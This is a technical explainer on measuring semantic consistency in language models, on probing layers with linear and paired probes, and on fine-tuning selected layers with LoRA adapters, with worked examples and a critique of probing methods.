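# Using linear probes to find the layers that carry semantic consistency, and fine-tuning only those layers

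## Semantic consistency, layers, probes and adapters

A language model is semantically consistent when it gives equivalent answers to inputs that mean the same thing but are worded differently. *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) gives an example of inconsistency in MedGemma-4B, a Google model that answers questions about medical images. When asked "Is there pleural effusion?" about a chest X-ray, the model answers yes, at odds of roughly 6,300 to 1. When asked "Is pleural fluid present?" about the same X-ray, it answers no, at odds of nearly 2 to 1. The two questions mean the same thing because pleural effusion is fluid around the lungs.

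Language models process text in a stack of layers. To find out which layers carry information about semantic consistency, researchers train simple classifiers, called probes, on the model's internal states. Some then retrain only the layers the probes identify. This takes less computation than retraining the whole model, and if inconsistency arises in a few layers, there is little reason to change the others. However, a high probe score may not mean that a layer is worth training, and it takes several kinds of evidence to establish whether it is.

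### Same meaning, similar states, same answer

Two questions can have the same meaning, produce similar internal states in the model, or get answers that agree. Any of these can be true without the others, though they are easy to confuse.

Wahle (2025), in *Language Modeling and Understanding Through Paraphrase Generation and Detection*, defines paraphrases as units of language that carry the same meaning but may use different words and structures. Shared words are a poor guide to whether two sentences mean the same thing. "Avoid procrastination" and "Stop postponing what you seek to do" have no word in common, while deleting "not" from "Do not postpone what you seek to do" reverses the advice. Anyone who measures consistency therefore has to check the paraphrases first. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Same Question, Different Answers*, kept a rewording only if a language model judged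 it equivalent and a second model found that each version entailed the other; human annotators agreed with the result in 92 to 98% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Evaluating the Effect of Question Wording Variations on Answer Consistency* includes phrases that seek agreement, and it is debatable whether a question with such a phrase still has quite the same meaning. Many models answered "Yes" more often when a question contained one.

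Similarity of internal states refers to the model's hidden states, the vectors (lists of numbers) it computes for each piece of text at each layer. In *Measuring and Improving Consistency in Pretrained Language Models*, Elazar, Kassner and colleagues (2021) examined last-layer hidden states for sentences that stated the same kind of fact about different subjects in different wordings. The states clustered mostly by wording rather than by subject. In all but one model, how they clustered had almost no correlation with how consistently the model answered. A model can evidently compute quite different vectors for two paraphrases and still answer both alike.

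Similarity between the questions themselves does not predict agreement much better. In *PSF-Med*, Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026) compared pairs of questions from a chest X-ray benchmark that changed a model's answer with pairs that did not. Mean cosine similarity (1 means that two vectors point the same way) was 0.966 for pairs that changed the answer and 0.969 for pairs that did not. The vectors came from a separate text encoder, so they measure similarity between the texts, not between the tested model's own states.

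The term "semantic consistency" refers only to the last of the three, agreement of answers, which is a fact about behaviour. Answers can agree and still be wrong. Elazar and colleagues gave BERT-large, an early language model from Google, three wordings of the question who created Yahoo! Messenger, and it filled in "Microsoft" all three times. In *Hallucinations Live in Variance*, Flouro and Chadwick (2026) removed about a third of the parameters of a small Qwen3 model. When asked in ten wordings for the largest planet, the original model named Jupiter, Neptune, Saturn and others, while the reduced model answered six times that it is the sun.

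A model can also be consistent because it makes little use of its input. In PSF-Med, MedGemma-27B changed its answers less often than the smaller MedGemma-4B, but it also gave the same answer in 85% of cases when a blank image replaced the X-ray, compared with 66% for MedGemma-4B. Some of its consistency probably comes from answering based on the question alone.

### Four measures

The simplest measure is the flip rate, the share of cases in which a paraphrase changes the model's answer. It depends on what counts as a case. Suppose two questions have four paraphrases each, and one of the eight paraphrases changes the model's answer. The flip rate is 12.5% if each pair of question and paraphrase is a case, but 50% if each question is a case and counts as flipped when at least one paraphrase changes its answer. Flip rates from different papers are comparable only if the papers count cases the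 same way.

The difference in answer margin also registers changes too small to flip an answer. For a yes-or-no question the margin is

m = log p(Yes) − log p(No),

and the measure is the absolute difference between the margins for the two wordings. If a model puts 90% on yes for one wording and 60% for the other, with the remainder on no, the margins are 2.20 and 0.41. The answer is yes both times, so there is no flip, but the margin has moved by 1.79. In the pleural effusion case the margins were 8.75 and −0.625, a difference of 9.375. Over 158 yes-or-no questions, Sadanandan and Behzadan found a flip rate of 14.6% for MedGemma-4B and a mean margin difference of 1.63.

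Spread of accuracy is a coarser measure. It is the difference between the highest and lowest accuracy on the same test under several prompt wordings, so accuracies of 71%, 74% and 66% give a spread of 8 points. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) describes an experiment with ten paraphrases per query in which performance swung by up to 45%. But a small spread does not show that a model answers consistently. If a model gets only the first five of ten questions right under one wording and only the last five right under another, its accuracy is 50% both times and the spread is zero, although the outcome changed on every question.

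Flips and margins suit short, fixed answers. For free text, Raj, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Semantic Consistency for Assuring Reliability of Large Language Models*, generalise the idea to the mean pairwise similarity of n answers y_1 to y_n:

C = 1/(n(n−1)) · Σ s(y_i, y_j), summed over all i ≠ j.

The function s scores how alike two answers are. Suppose three wordings of a question produce "Paris", "Paris" and "the French capital". If s is 1 for identical strings and 0 otherwise, only one of the three pairs matches and C is 0.33. If s compares meanings and gives 1, 0.9 and 0.9, C is 0.93. C therefore depends heavily on s, which is usually another language model that makes its own errors.

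### From ParaRel to 2026

Elazar and colleagues did much to make semantic consistency measurable with their benchmark ParaRel, which contains 328 sentence patterns for 38 relations, such as the relation between a television series and its network. The model fills the blank in "Homeland originally aired on ..." and in "Homeland premiered on ...", choosing from a list of possible answers, which makes the task easier. A relation with n patterns has n(n−1)/2 pairs of patterns per subject, and the consistency score is the share of pairs for which the model's two predictions match.

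The best model, BERT-large, scored 61.1% on consistency. It filled the blank correctly 48.1% of the time with the standard pattern, but it was correct with every pattern for only 29.5% of subjects. A baseline that always gave the most common answer for a relation was 23.1% accurate and, by construction, perfectly consistent.

Elazar and colleagues also found that consistency correlated with accuracy, with coefficients between 0.67 and 0.82 depending on the model. Raj and colleagues, however, concluded that the two are independent. The studies may not conflict. Each ParaRel correlation is for a single model, which is more consistent on the relations it knows well. Raj and colleagues compared models of different sizes on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, where a larger model can repeat a misconception more consistently.

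These early models had at most a few hundred million parameters. The problem has since shrunk, but unevenly. Faghih and colleagues tested 13 models, up to GPT-4.1 and the Qwen 3 family, with random word selection turned off. Paraphrasing the questions changed average accuracy by 0 to 5 points in most cases, but individual answers changed far more. On TruthfulQA, Qwen-3 1.7B scored 16.9% both with the original wordings and by majority vote across paraphrases, yet the two verdicts (correct, incorrect or not attempted) differed on 23% of the questions, with gains on some cancelling losses on others. On grade-school mathematics, the rate of such mismatches fell from 17.7% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to about 4% for the largest, and was 3.1% for GPT-4.1. On a test of obscure facts, however, GPT-4.1 still had a rate of 13.9%.

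Part of what looks like inconsistency is a change of format. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, built the ParaConsist benchmark from 150 queries with five variants each and ran it on five compact models. When a prompt asked for a bare label or a single choice, a reworded version often produced conversational prose instead. Only about 22% of the responses to reworded prompts of this type contained the correct label. The kind of task predicted these failures better than the choice of model did. A search for the layer responsible for inconsistency in such data may therefore find the layer that determines the format of the reply rather than one related to the facts.

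In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), however, five large models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, each gave the same moral verdict on both wordings in 9 or 10 of 10 pairs. With only ten pairs, the uncertainty on each score is around 20 percentage points either way. Still, the result fits the trend with size, and it is a reason not to assume that flip rates from small models apply to the strongest ones.

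### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all of these models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and assigns each token a vector. The layers then update these vectors one after another; MedGemma-4B has 34 layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from one token's position to another, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), a small network that transforms the vector at each position separately. What the layer computes is added to what was already there:

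h_(l+1) = h_l + f_l(h_l)

Here h_l stands for the hidden states that enter layer l, and f_l for everything that the layer's heads and MLP compute from them. Writing the rule out for all L layers gives

h_L = h_0 + f_0(h_0) + f_1(h_1) + ... + f_(L−1)(h_(L−1)).

This running sum is the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the final token's hidden state into a score for every token in its vocabulary, then converts these scores into probabilities for the next token. The answer margin of a yes-or-no question is the difference between two of these scores.

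Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so whatever layer 5 adds is still there at layer 20 unless a layer in between adds something that cancels it. It stays there even if no later layer uses it.

### Probes, interventions and adapters

A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on frozen hidden states to predict a chosen label. For a label with two values it computes

p(y = 1 | h) = σ(w · h + b), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

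Training adjusts only the weights w and the number b to fit the predicted probabilities to the labels as well as possible; the language model does not change. With a toy hidden state h = (1, 0.5), weights w = (2, −1) and b = 0, the weighted sum is 1.5 and the probe gives the label a probability of 0.82. If the probe is more accurate than chance on examples not used in training, the label is readable at that layer. Training one probe per layer gives a layer profile, the curve of accuracy against layer number. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio proposed the method in 2016 in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, where they applied it to image classifiers. Semantic consistency concerns two inputs, so a probe for it, called a paired probe, takes in the hidden states of both, combined in one of several ways.

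Probes don't change a model's behaviour, but activation patching and steering do. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another to test their effect on the output. Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model runs, without changing the weights.

Both tools work on whole hidden states or on parts of them, which are often extracted with a sparse autoencoder. This separate network turns a hidden state h into a long list of features, f = ReLU(W_enc h + b), where ReLU sets negative values to zero, and then rebuilds h as W_dec f. Training keeps most features at zero for any given token, in the hope that each nonzero feature corresponds to something a person can recognise. The autoencoder that Sadanandan and Behzadan used for PSF-Med has about 16,000 features, with about 77 active at a time.

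The pleural effusion case shows how these tools can be used together. One feature at layer 17 had an activation of 0 for the first question and 268 for the second. When Sadanandan and Behzadan removed that difference from the second run, the margin rose from −0.625 to 2.0 and the answer returned to yes. This recovered 28% of the shift, compared with an average of 8% for ten randomly chosen features. *LF-Steering* (2025) also adjusts such features. If a prompt activates a feature linked to inconsistency, the method adds an average correction to it.

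Fine-tuning changes the weights themselves. LoRA, or low-rank adaptation, which Edward Hu and colleagues introduced, does this cheaply. It freezes a weight matrix W and trains a small addition to it:

W′ = W + BA

If W is a d by k matrix, then B is d by r and A is r by k, where the rank r is small. B and A together form an adapter, which has r(d + k) trainable parameters, compared with dk in W. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, that is 131,072 parameters instead of 16,777,216, or 0.8%. Targeted fine-tuning trains only a chosen subset of layers, or adapters attached to them, and keeps the rest frozen. Sadanandan and Behzadan attached adapters only to layers 15 to 19 of MedGemma-4B, around the feature they had found, and so trained 4.38 million parameters, about 0.1% of the model.

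### From a readable layer to a trained one

Together, these tools suggest probing every layer, finding the one where consistency is most readable, and training that layer. This procedure assumes that if consistency is readable at a layer, the model uses the information there, and that this makes the layer the best one to train. *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* (2025) follows similar reasoning but edits the model instead of training it. It locates the attention heads and MLPs that contribute to consistency and adds biases to them. This improved consistency, but the method still performed worse than supervised fine-tuning.

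A model may not use the information that a probe can read from one of its layers. Because the residual stream carries information forward, a probe at layer 20 may pick up something that layer 5 added and that no later layer acts on. It may also pick up something that merely accompanies inconsistency in the data, such as an unusual turn of phrase. To show that the model uses the information, one has to change it inside the model and see the output change.

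Even if the model uses the information that a probe finds in a layer, that layer may not be the best one to train. An adapter changes the input to every later layer, so training an earlier layer might remove the difference between two wordings before it reaches the layer where the probe found it. Training a later layer might compensate for the difference instead. Probes and patches don't measure how much a layer's weights can improve under training, so finding the best layer requires training different layers and comparing the results.

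## How a probe is trained on pairs of inputs

Researchers train all the paired probes in a layer profile on the same pairs and labels. Two studies that use this method can still measure different things, depending on what their labels represent and how they combine the two hidden states.

### From two prompts to a layer profile

Training a probe starts with making pairs of prompts, and *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing* describes a typical way to do this. The researchers had GPT-4 reword a task instruction in 30 ways and kept six of the rewordings for the final test. They combined the other 24 with every training item, such as a sentence whose sentiment the model has to classify, which gave each item 24 · 23/2 = 276 pairs of prompts. The target model answered the prompts, and the researchers sampled 250 pairs with matching answers and 250 without.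 The balance matters because if 90% of the pairs had matching answers, a probe could be 90% accurate by predicting a match every time.

Next, the model processes each prompt in a separate run, and the researcher saves its hidden states at every layer. A prompt of T tokens has T states per layer, which have to become one vector. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes out the two usual rules:

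last token: h = h_T

mean over tokens: h = (h_1 + h_2 + ... + h_T)/T

In most current language models, a token's state can depend only on that token and the ones before it, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole prompt. The model also starts its answer from this position, which is one reason *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) uses the states there. Averaging the states over all tokens probably preserves more about individual words but dilutes what the model computes only at the end.

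Either way, the states should be read before the answer begins. Braun, who uses probes to test whether a model saw benchmark questions in training, points out that a state computed over an answer can reveal how the model rates that answer. Agreement would be even easier to detect from such states, since the probe's input would already contain both answers.

The researcher then combines the two vectors h_p and h_q into one input and fits a linear classifier to the labels. If each state has 4,096 numbers, placing them end to end gives 8,192, and with only 400 training pairs a linear classifier can almost always fit the training labels perfectly, even random ones. Regularisation limits this by adding a penalty on large weights to the usual loss:

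−Σ [y_i log p_i + (1 − y_i) log(1 − p_i)] + λ‖w‖²

Here y_i is the label of pair i, p_i is the probability that the probe gives it, and λ is the strength of the penalty. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, gives a full pipeline for single prompts. He standardised each dimension of the hidden state, kept the principal components that held 95% of the variance, and chose the penalty by cross-validation within the training data. Li and Subramani (2025), in *Model Internal Sleuthing*, used ridge regression instead. Its weights have a closed-form solution, W = (XᵀX + λI)⁻¹XᵀY, which is convenient when fitting a classifier at every layer of 25 models. In both cases the means, scales and components must be computed from the training data alone, because otherwise the test pairs would influence the probe.

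The last step is to score each layer's probe on held-out pairs. Besides accuracy, many papers report AUC, the chance that the probe ranks a random positive pair above a random negative one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 even when one label is more common than the other.

### What the label asks

The label can record whether the two inputs mean the same thing. Such a label comes from a dataset or human judges, so it is the same for every model. A probe trained on it shows whether sameness of meaning can be read from the model's activations, but not whether the model uses it. Deng (2026) put two sentences into one prompt in *Computation Over Geometry* and trained probes to tell paraphrases from other pairs. The probes reached an AUC of about 0.90 for Llama 3 8B and 0.92 for Mistral 7B. When asked directly whether the sentences meant the same thing, both models scored only about 0.61.

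Alternatively, every pair is a paraphrase pair, and the label records semantic consistency, meaning whether the model gave both inputs the same answer. The label applies only to that model at that stage of training, so a researcher who probes the model again after fine-tuning has to collect new answers. It is also noisy where the answer margin is close to zero, because a trivial change can flip both the answer and the label.

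Some studies instead use minimal pairs, two texts that differ in only a word or two, to train probes to detect which text has a given property. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, trained probes to separate sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". The probe gets one sentence at a time, and the pairing only keeps the rest of the sentence constant. In the small open model OLMo-2 1B, such probes averaged about 95% accuracy across layers after just 4,000 training steps. A probe can be this accurate at a layer even if the model answers paraphrases quite differently, so a profile for betrayal or sentiment cannot substitute for a profile for consistency.

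### Why concatenation cannot represent agreement

The simplest way to combine two hidden states is concatenation, which places one after the other. It is also the method in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency*. A linear probe on the result has a weight vector of twice the usual length. If its two halves are w1 and w2, the probe computes

score = w1·h_p + w2·h_q + b

and predicts agreement when the score is positive. The first term depends only on the first prompt and the second only on the second prompt. Nothing in the score depends on the two together.

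Suppose that each hidden state is a single number, 1 if the model is about to answer yes and 0 if it is about to answer no. A probe for agreement would have to satisfy four conditions:

- (0,0) agree: b > 0
- (1,1) agree: w1 + w2 + b > 0
- (0,1) differ: w2 + b < 0
- (1,0) differ: w1 + b < 0

Adding the first two inequalities gives w1 + w2 + 2b > 0, and adding the last two gives w1 + w2 + 2b < 0. No weights can satisfy both, so no linear probe on concatenated states gets all four cases right.

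Adding dimensions does not help, because the same two sums contradict each other even if w1·h_p becomes any function of the first prompt and w2·h_q any function of the second. The four cases also occur in practice. If a model answers yes to two wordings of a question and no to two others, and the dataset contains the right four pairs of these wordings, the probe must get at least one of those pairs wrong.

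A probe could still get three of the four cases right, for 75% accuracy. With w1 = w2 = −1 and b = 0.5, it gets only (1,1) wrong. But logistic regression doesn't learn these weights. If the four cases are equally common, h_p and h_q each average 0.5 among both agreeing and differing pairs, so the slope of the loss is zero where both weights are zero. Since the loss is convex, this is its minimum, and the trained probe gives every pair a probability of 0.5.

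The same calculation applies to real hidden states. If the first prompts have the same average state in consistent and inconsistent pairs, and so do the second prompts, logistic regression on concatenated states has no signal to fit. Above-chance accuracy on new pairs, beyond sampling noise, must come from cues in the individual prompts. This is an inference from the algebra, and no study of semantic consistency has tested it directly.

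For example, suppose a model answers yes to 90% of the wordings of a question. If it is about to answer no to one of them, its answer to a randomly chosen partner will probably differ, and the probe can predict this without any information about the partner. Or the model may handle one wording badly, so that most pairs with that wording are inconsistent. Such cues may be useful for repairing the model, but a layer where a probe can read them is not necessarily a layer where the model represents the two questions as equivalent.

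Deng's experiments fit this inference, though they label pairs by whether the questions mean the same thing rather than whether their answers are the same. On a dataset of duplicate questions from the website Quora, probes on concatenated states reached an AUC of 0.72 to 0.77. Deng then rebuilt the test so that each first question appeared once with a duplicate and once with a non-duplicate that shared about as many words. The first question alone could no longer predict the label, and the AUC fell to between 0.55 and 0.60. Cues in the individual questions are a better explanation for the higher scores than Deng's, which is that duplicates share a topic. The probe adds a separate term for each question, so it can't detect whether the two have anything in common.

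### Differences, products and joint runs

Other combinations do make agreement available to a linear probe. In the toy example, the absolute difference is 0 whenever the answers agree and 1 whenever they don't:

| h_p | h_q | Same answer? | Absolute difference | Product | Product after centring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | yes | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 1 | no | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |
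| 1 | 0 | no | 1 | 0 | −0.25 |

The score 0.5 − |h_p − h_q| classifies all four pairs correctly. The elementwise product fails on the raw numbers because (0,0) and (0,1) both give 0, but it works once the researcher subtracts the mean of 0.5 from each state. The method therefore standardises the states before multiplying them.

*Sentence-BERT* (2019), which trained a model to produce sentence vectors, found that the method of combining two vectors during training affected the results much more than the method of pooling tokens. Two earlier systems for producing sentence vectors gave their classifiers both vectors, their absolute difference and their product.

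A probe trained on absolute differences can still fail on real hidden states, because absolute differences discard the sign of each coordinate's change. Suppose the answer depends on the sum of two coordinates. A change of (1, 1) moves the sum by 2 and a change of (1, −1) leaves it unchanged, but both have the absolute difference (1, 1). For yes-or-no questions, it may be better to choose a direction u that separates yes from no and use |u·(h_p − h_q)|. If the hidden states are taken after the last layer and its normalisation step, then with the right u this value is the absolute difference between the two inputs' answer margins.

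In Deng's tests, neither differences nor products were enough to detect sameness of meaning. The test pairs came from PAWS-X, where paraphrases and non-paraphrases both share most of their words. For Qwen2.5-7B, a probe on both the product and the absolute difference had an AUC of 0.57, and a probe on the concatenated states had an AUC of 0.48. Deng also ran both sentences through the model in a single prompt and trained a probe on the last token. Its AUC was 0.94, but fell to 0.52 when Deng replaced the second sentence with an unrelated one.

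In a joint run, the model reads both sentences in one input, so its attention heads can compare them, which is why the probe does so well. This measures whether the model can recognise a paraphrase. But someone who asks about pleural effusion gives the model only one wording, so the hidden states behind its answers to two different wordings come from separate runs.

### Contrast-consistent search

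All these probes need labels. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, replaced them with a logical constraint. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), writes out a question such as "Are cats mammals?" twice, once with the answer "Yes" (x⁺) and once with "No" (x⁻). Exactly one of the two is true. The most obvious difference between the two hidden states is the last word, so the method subtracts from each state the average of all the "Yes" states or all the "No" states. A linear probe then turns each state into a probability p of being true, and training minimises the average of

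[p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]² + min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. A probe that always gives 0.5 would minimise it, but the second term adds a penalty of 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, the loss is 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05. The probe's answer is the average of p(x⁺) and 1 − p(x⁻), here 0.85. Since the loss is nearly the same when true and false are swapped, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment of the labels gave the higher accuracy.

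Averaged over five models, CCS was 71.2% accurate, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers (after correcting for their bias towards one label) and 83.7% for logistic regression with labels. Logistic regression could use concatenated states here without the problem above, because it can be possible to tell from either state alone whether the right answer is yes. The accuracy of CCS varied about half as much across prompt wordings as that of the models' answers (a standard deviation of 3.2 points against 6.1), which is more relevant to semantic consistency than average accuracy is.

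However, the constraint is much too weak to single out truth. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) prove this in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. For any yes-or-no feature h of the question, setting p(x⁺) = h and p(x⁻) = 1 − h makes both terms zero. They also added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to prompts about film reviews. Many of the CCS probes they trained on Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, then separated the two words perfectly, while accuracy on the sentiment of the reviews fell to chance.

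The feature CCS finds can depend on the random starting weights. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) ran CCS from 30 starts at layer 16 of Llama-2-7B. Accuracy hardly varied on some datasets but had a standard deviation of 14 points on another. They trace part of the method's behaviour to the second term of the CCS loss, which favours directions in which hidden states vary a lot. Their replacement compares the sums and differences of paired states and has an exact solution, so it doesn't depend on starting weights.

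Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2026), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, extended CCS from two inputs to four. They took a safe statement and a harmful counterpart, and followed each with "Yes" and with "No". If x̄ marks the harmful statement, their contradiction index is

CI = p(x⁺)p(x̄⁺) + p(x⁻)p(x̄⁻)

A probe that accepts the safe statement at 0.92 and the harmful one at 0.11, with 0.08 and 0.89 for the "No" versions, has an index of 0.17. One that accepts both, at 0.85 and 0.88, has an index of 0.77 if its "No" values are 0.15 and 0.12. A second measure, polar consistency, compares accepting one statement with rejecting the other:

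PC = ½[(p(x⁺) − p(x̄⁻))² + (p(x⁻) − p(x̄⁺))²]

The full measure is negative when the "Yes" and "No" versions favour opposite statements. It is about 0.001 in the good case above, but a probe that gives 0.5 to everything scores 0, so polar consistency means little without accuracy and the contradiction index.

Sadiekh and colleagues applied the method to every layer of 16 models with up to 9 billion parameters. As a control, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this shifted polar consistency by 0.274 and the contradiction index by 0.322 on average. Switching between negated and freely reworded counterparts shifted them by only 0.030 and 0.073. The comparison included only results with an accuracy of 62.5% or more. In those results, the probes evidently responded to more than the presence of an extra token.

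CCS relies on negation, where one of two statements must be false. For paraphrases, the corresponding constraint would be p(x_p) = p(x_q), which is even weaker because any feature that both wordings share satisfies it, including the question's topic.

### How good the best layer really is

Whatever the probe, a layer profile contains sampling error. If a probe's true accuracy is 75% and there are 100 test pairs, the standard error is

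√(0.75 · 0.25 / 100) ≈ 0.043,

or 4.3 percentage points. Now suppose that all 32 layers of a model have a true accuracy of 75% and that their errors are independent. The highest of 32 independent draws from a normal distribution lies on average about 2.07 standard deviations above the mean. The best layer would therefore score about 84%, which is 9 points too good, and it could be any of the 32.

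In reality, the layers are tested on the same pairs, and a pair that is hard at layer 17 is usually hard at layer 18. If the errors of any two layers have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). At ρ = 0.8, the inflation is about 4 points instead of 9.

To avoid inflating a probe's accuracy, researchers can choose the layer on one set of pairs and report its accuracy on another. Nested cross-validation does this repeatedly, choosing the layer within each training set and scoring it once on the matching test set. Measured this way, the inflation is often small for language models. *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), which probed 12 layers per model, found between 0.1 and 1.9 points. *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models* (2026), which studied models of brain recordings, found much more, with an average of 3.4 points and a maximum of 19.1.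 In 9 of its 36 comparisons, a middle layer seemed to beat the output only because the researchers had picked it on the test data.

A probe can score reliably even when its best layer is uncertain. Di Cicco probed the last eight layers of a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters to predict whether code the model had not yet written would pass its tests. The AUC was 0.88, but the best layer varied across 50 random splits. Layer 30 was best most often, in only 16 splits, while layer 29 was best in 13 and layer 33 in eight. Deng's best layers were more stable. Choosing the layer on development data instead of test data gave the same layer for 26 of 30 models, but Deng probed only at widely spaced depths.

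The difference between two layers' probe scores matters more than either score when choosing which layer to fine-tune. Since both probes are tested on the same pairs, the difference depends only on the pairs that one probe gets right and the other gets wrong. If, out of 100 pairs, only the layer 18 probe is right on seven and only the layer 19 probe is right on three, layer 18 leads by 4 percentage points with a standard error of about 3, which is weak evidence for preferring it.

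### Leakage and what words alone can predict

Held-out pairs that share parts with the training pairs are not fully independent of them. The 500 pairs in *Enhancing Semantic Consistency* use 24 instruction wordings, and the researchers describe a 4:1 split without saying whether the training and test sets share wordings. With 400 training pairs, each wording would appear in about 33 pairs on average. If one instruction often makes the model reply with a sentence instead of a label, the probe can learn to recognise that instruction and predict a mismatch. It will then do well on test pairs with the same instruction but may fail on pairs with a new one.

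This problem also arises when biologists predict which genes or molecules interact. *Predicting synthetic lethal interactions using conserved patterns in protein interaction networks* describes earlier work in which models performed significantly better when the genes in the test pairs had also appeared in training. *Uncover miRNA-Disease Association by Exploiting Global Network Similarity* therefore reports separate results for test pairs with both, one, or neither of their members in the training data, a breakdown that would also suit pairs of prompts.

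A grouped split prevents the overlap. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) keeps all states from one question in the same fold, because states from one chain of reasoning resemble each other. Paraphrase pairs need grouping by wording as well as by item, which leaves fewer usable pairs. If 18 of the 24 wordings go to training and six to testing, then 153 of the 276 possible pairs of wordings are available for training and 15 for testing, and the researcher has to discard the 108 that mix the two groups.

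Grouping does not remove cues that hold across the whole dataset. When the label is sameness of meaning, the most important cue is word overlap. In the Quora data, questions that share many words are usually duplicates. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019) built the *PAWS* dataset without this shortcut, using pairs such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". According to *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019), BERT was about 91% accurate on the Quora data but only 32% accurate on PAWS. Deng went further and matched the word overlap of paraphrases and non-paraphrases, so that predicting the label from the number of shared words was close to chance.

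Another safeguard is to train a simple classifier on word counts and compare its accuracy with the probe's. Reblitz-Richardson did this for the moral sentence pairs. When the pairs differed in a loaded word such as "betrayed", the word-count classifier was 86% accurate, so much of the probe's 96% accuracy could come from word choice. The classifier was 63% accurate on a harder set, in which mild words changed the moral meaning only in context. Reblitz-Richardson then trained on three kinds of sentence construction and tested on a fourth that shared almost none of their contrasting words. The probe was still 85% accurate, while the word-count classifier was only 60% accurate. This baseline complements control tasks, which test how well a probe can learn arbitrary labels.

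Prompt length needs the same check. In Di Cicco's data, length alone predicted, with an AUC of 0.66, whether the code would work. After he removed the linear effect of length from every dimension of the hidden states, the probe's AUC fell only from 0.88 to 0.84. The baseline for a consistency probe should include the lengths and words of both prompts, and which wordings they use.

Surface differences between texts can make a probe's accuracy vary across layers, as well as raise it overall. Braun measured how well probes separate two sets of texts by surface differences alone in Pythia, a family of open language models. This baseline accuracy varied by up to 29 points across layers, and it varied more where the texts differed more. A clear peak in the middle layers therefore doesn't prove that a probe has found more than a difference in wording.

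## Layer-by-layer measurements of semantic consistency

Only a few studies have measured semantic consistency layer by layer, using labels for whether a model's answers agree. Others have measured related properties, such as how close the hidden states of two paraphrases are. The layer profiles often differ, probably more because the studies measured different things than because they used different models.

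### Agreement between answers

The earliest of these profiles comes from *Enhancing Semantic Consistency of Large Language Models through Model Editing*, which Jingyuan Yang and colleagues first published in 2024. They studied Meta's 2023 model Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. They trained their probes on 400 pairs of prompts and tested them on 100. They trained a separate classifier for each attention head and each MLP, rather than for each whole layer, using what that component computed at the last token of the two prompts. With 32 heads and one MLP per layer, that makes 1,056 classifiers for each dataset.

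The researchers published heat maps of the scores for two of their five datasets, one on the sentiment of film reviews and one on capital cities. High scores clustered in layers 11 to 32, while components in the first layers scored around 50%, no better than guessing. This narrows the search by only a third, to 22 of the 32 layers. The ranking of individual components is unreliable. On 100 balanced test pairs, the score of a component with no signal has a standard error of 5 percentage points, so the best of 1,056 such components would score about 66% by luck if their errors were independent. But high scores due to luck would be spread evenly over the layers, so the contrast between early and later layers is probably real.

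The 50% scores mean that the classifiers could not predict agreement from the outputs of early components. Yang and colleagues infer that these components treat the two prompts as identical, but this doesn't follow, because the outputs may still differ a great deal between the two wordings.

In *LF-Steering* (2025), the same group repeated the measurement with the same model, kind of label and 4:1 split, but probed the hidden states of whole layers. Accuracy was highest in layers 17 to 32 and about 65% in the earlier ones. The researchers suggest that the final layers matter most for the model's decision, that differences in meaning in the middle layers lead to different predictions, and that early layers capture mainly syntax and literal wording. These accuracies are compatible with this explanation but do not test it.

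The early layers scored 65% here and 50% before, most likely because the researchers this time probed the hidden state after each layer instead of the output of each head. A head's output is a single addition to the residual stream, while the hidden state is the whole sum, and a probe may be able to read a cue from the sum that it can't read from any one component. Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, found a similar difference when they trained probes to recognise relations between words. Probes on a layer's full output mostly did better than probes on its attention or MLP output alone, and the gap was largest for synonyms.

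The early cue is probably a property of the individual prompts, such as a troublesome instruction, that a probe can detect long before the model has computed an answer. It is unlikely to be agreement itself, which a linear probe on concatenated states cannot represent. Sampling error may also contribute, but the 15-point gap is about twice its standard error, and the higher figure recurs across many early layers.

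A test set of 100 pairs is enough to separate layers that differ greatly. Suppose an early layer scores 65% and a later one 80%, and the two probes disagree on 35 pairs. The 15-point lead then has a standard error of 5.7 points. Neighbouring layers are much harder to rank. If two probes disagree on 10% of pairs, a 3-point lead needs about 440 test pairs to reach two standard errors. The boundaries at layers 11 and 17 are therefore approximate, and neither study gives good evidence for a single best layer.

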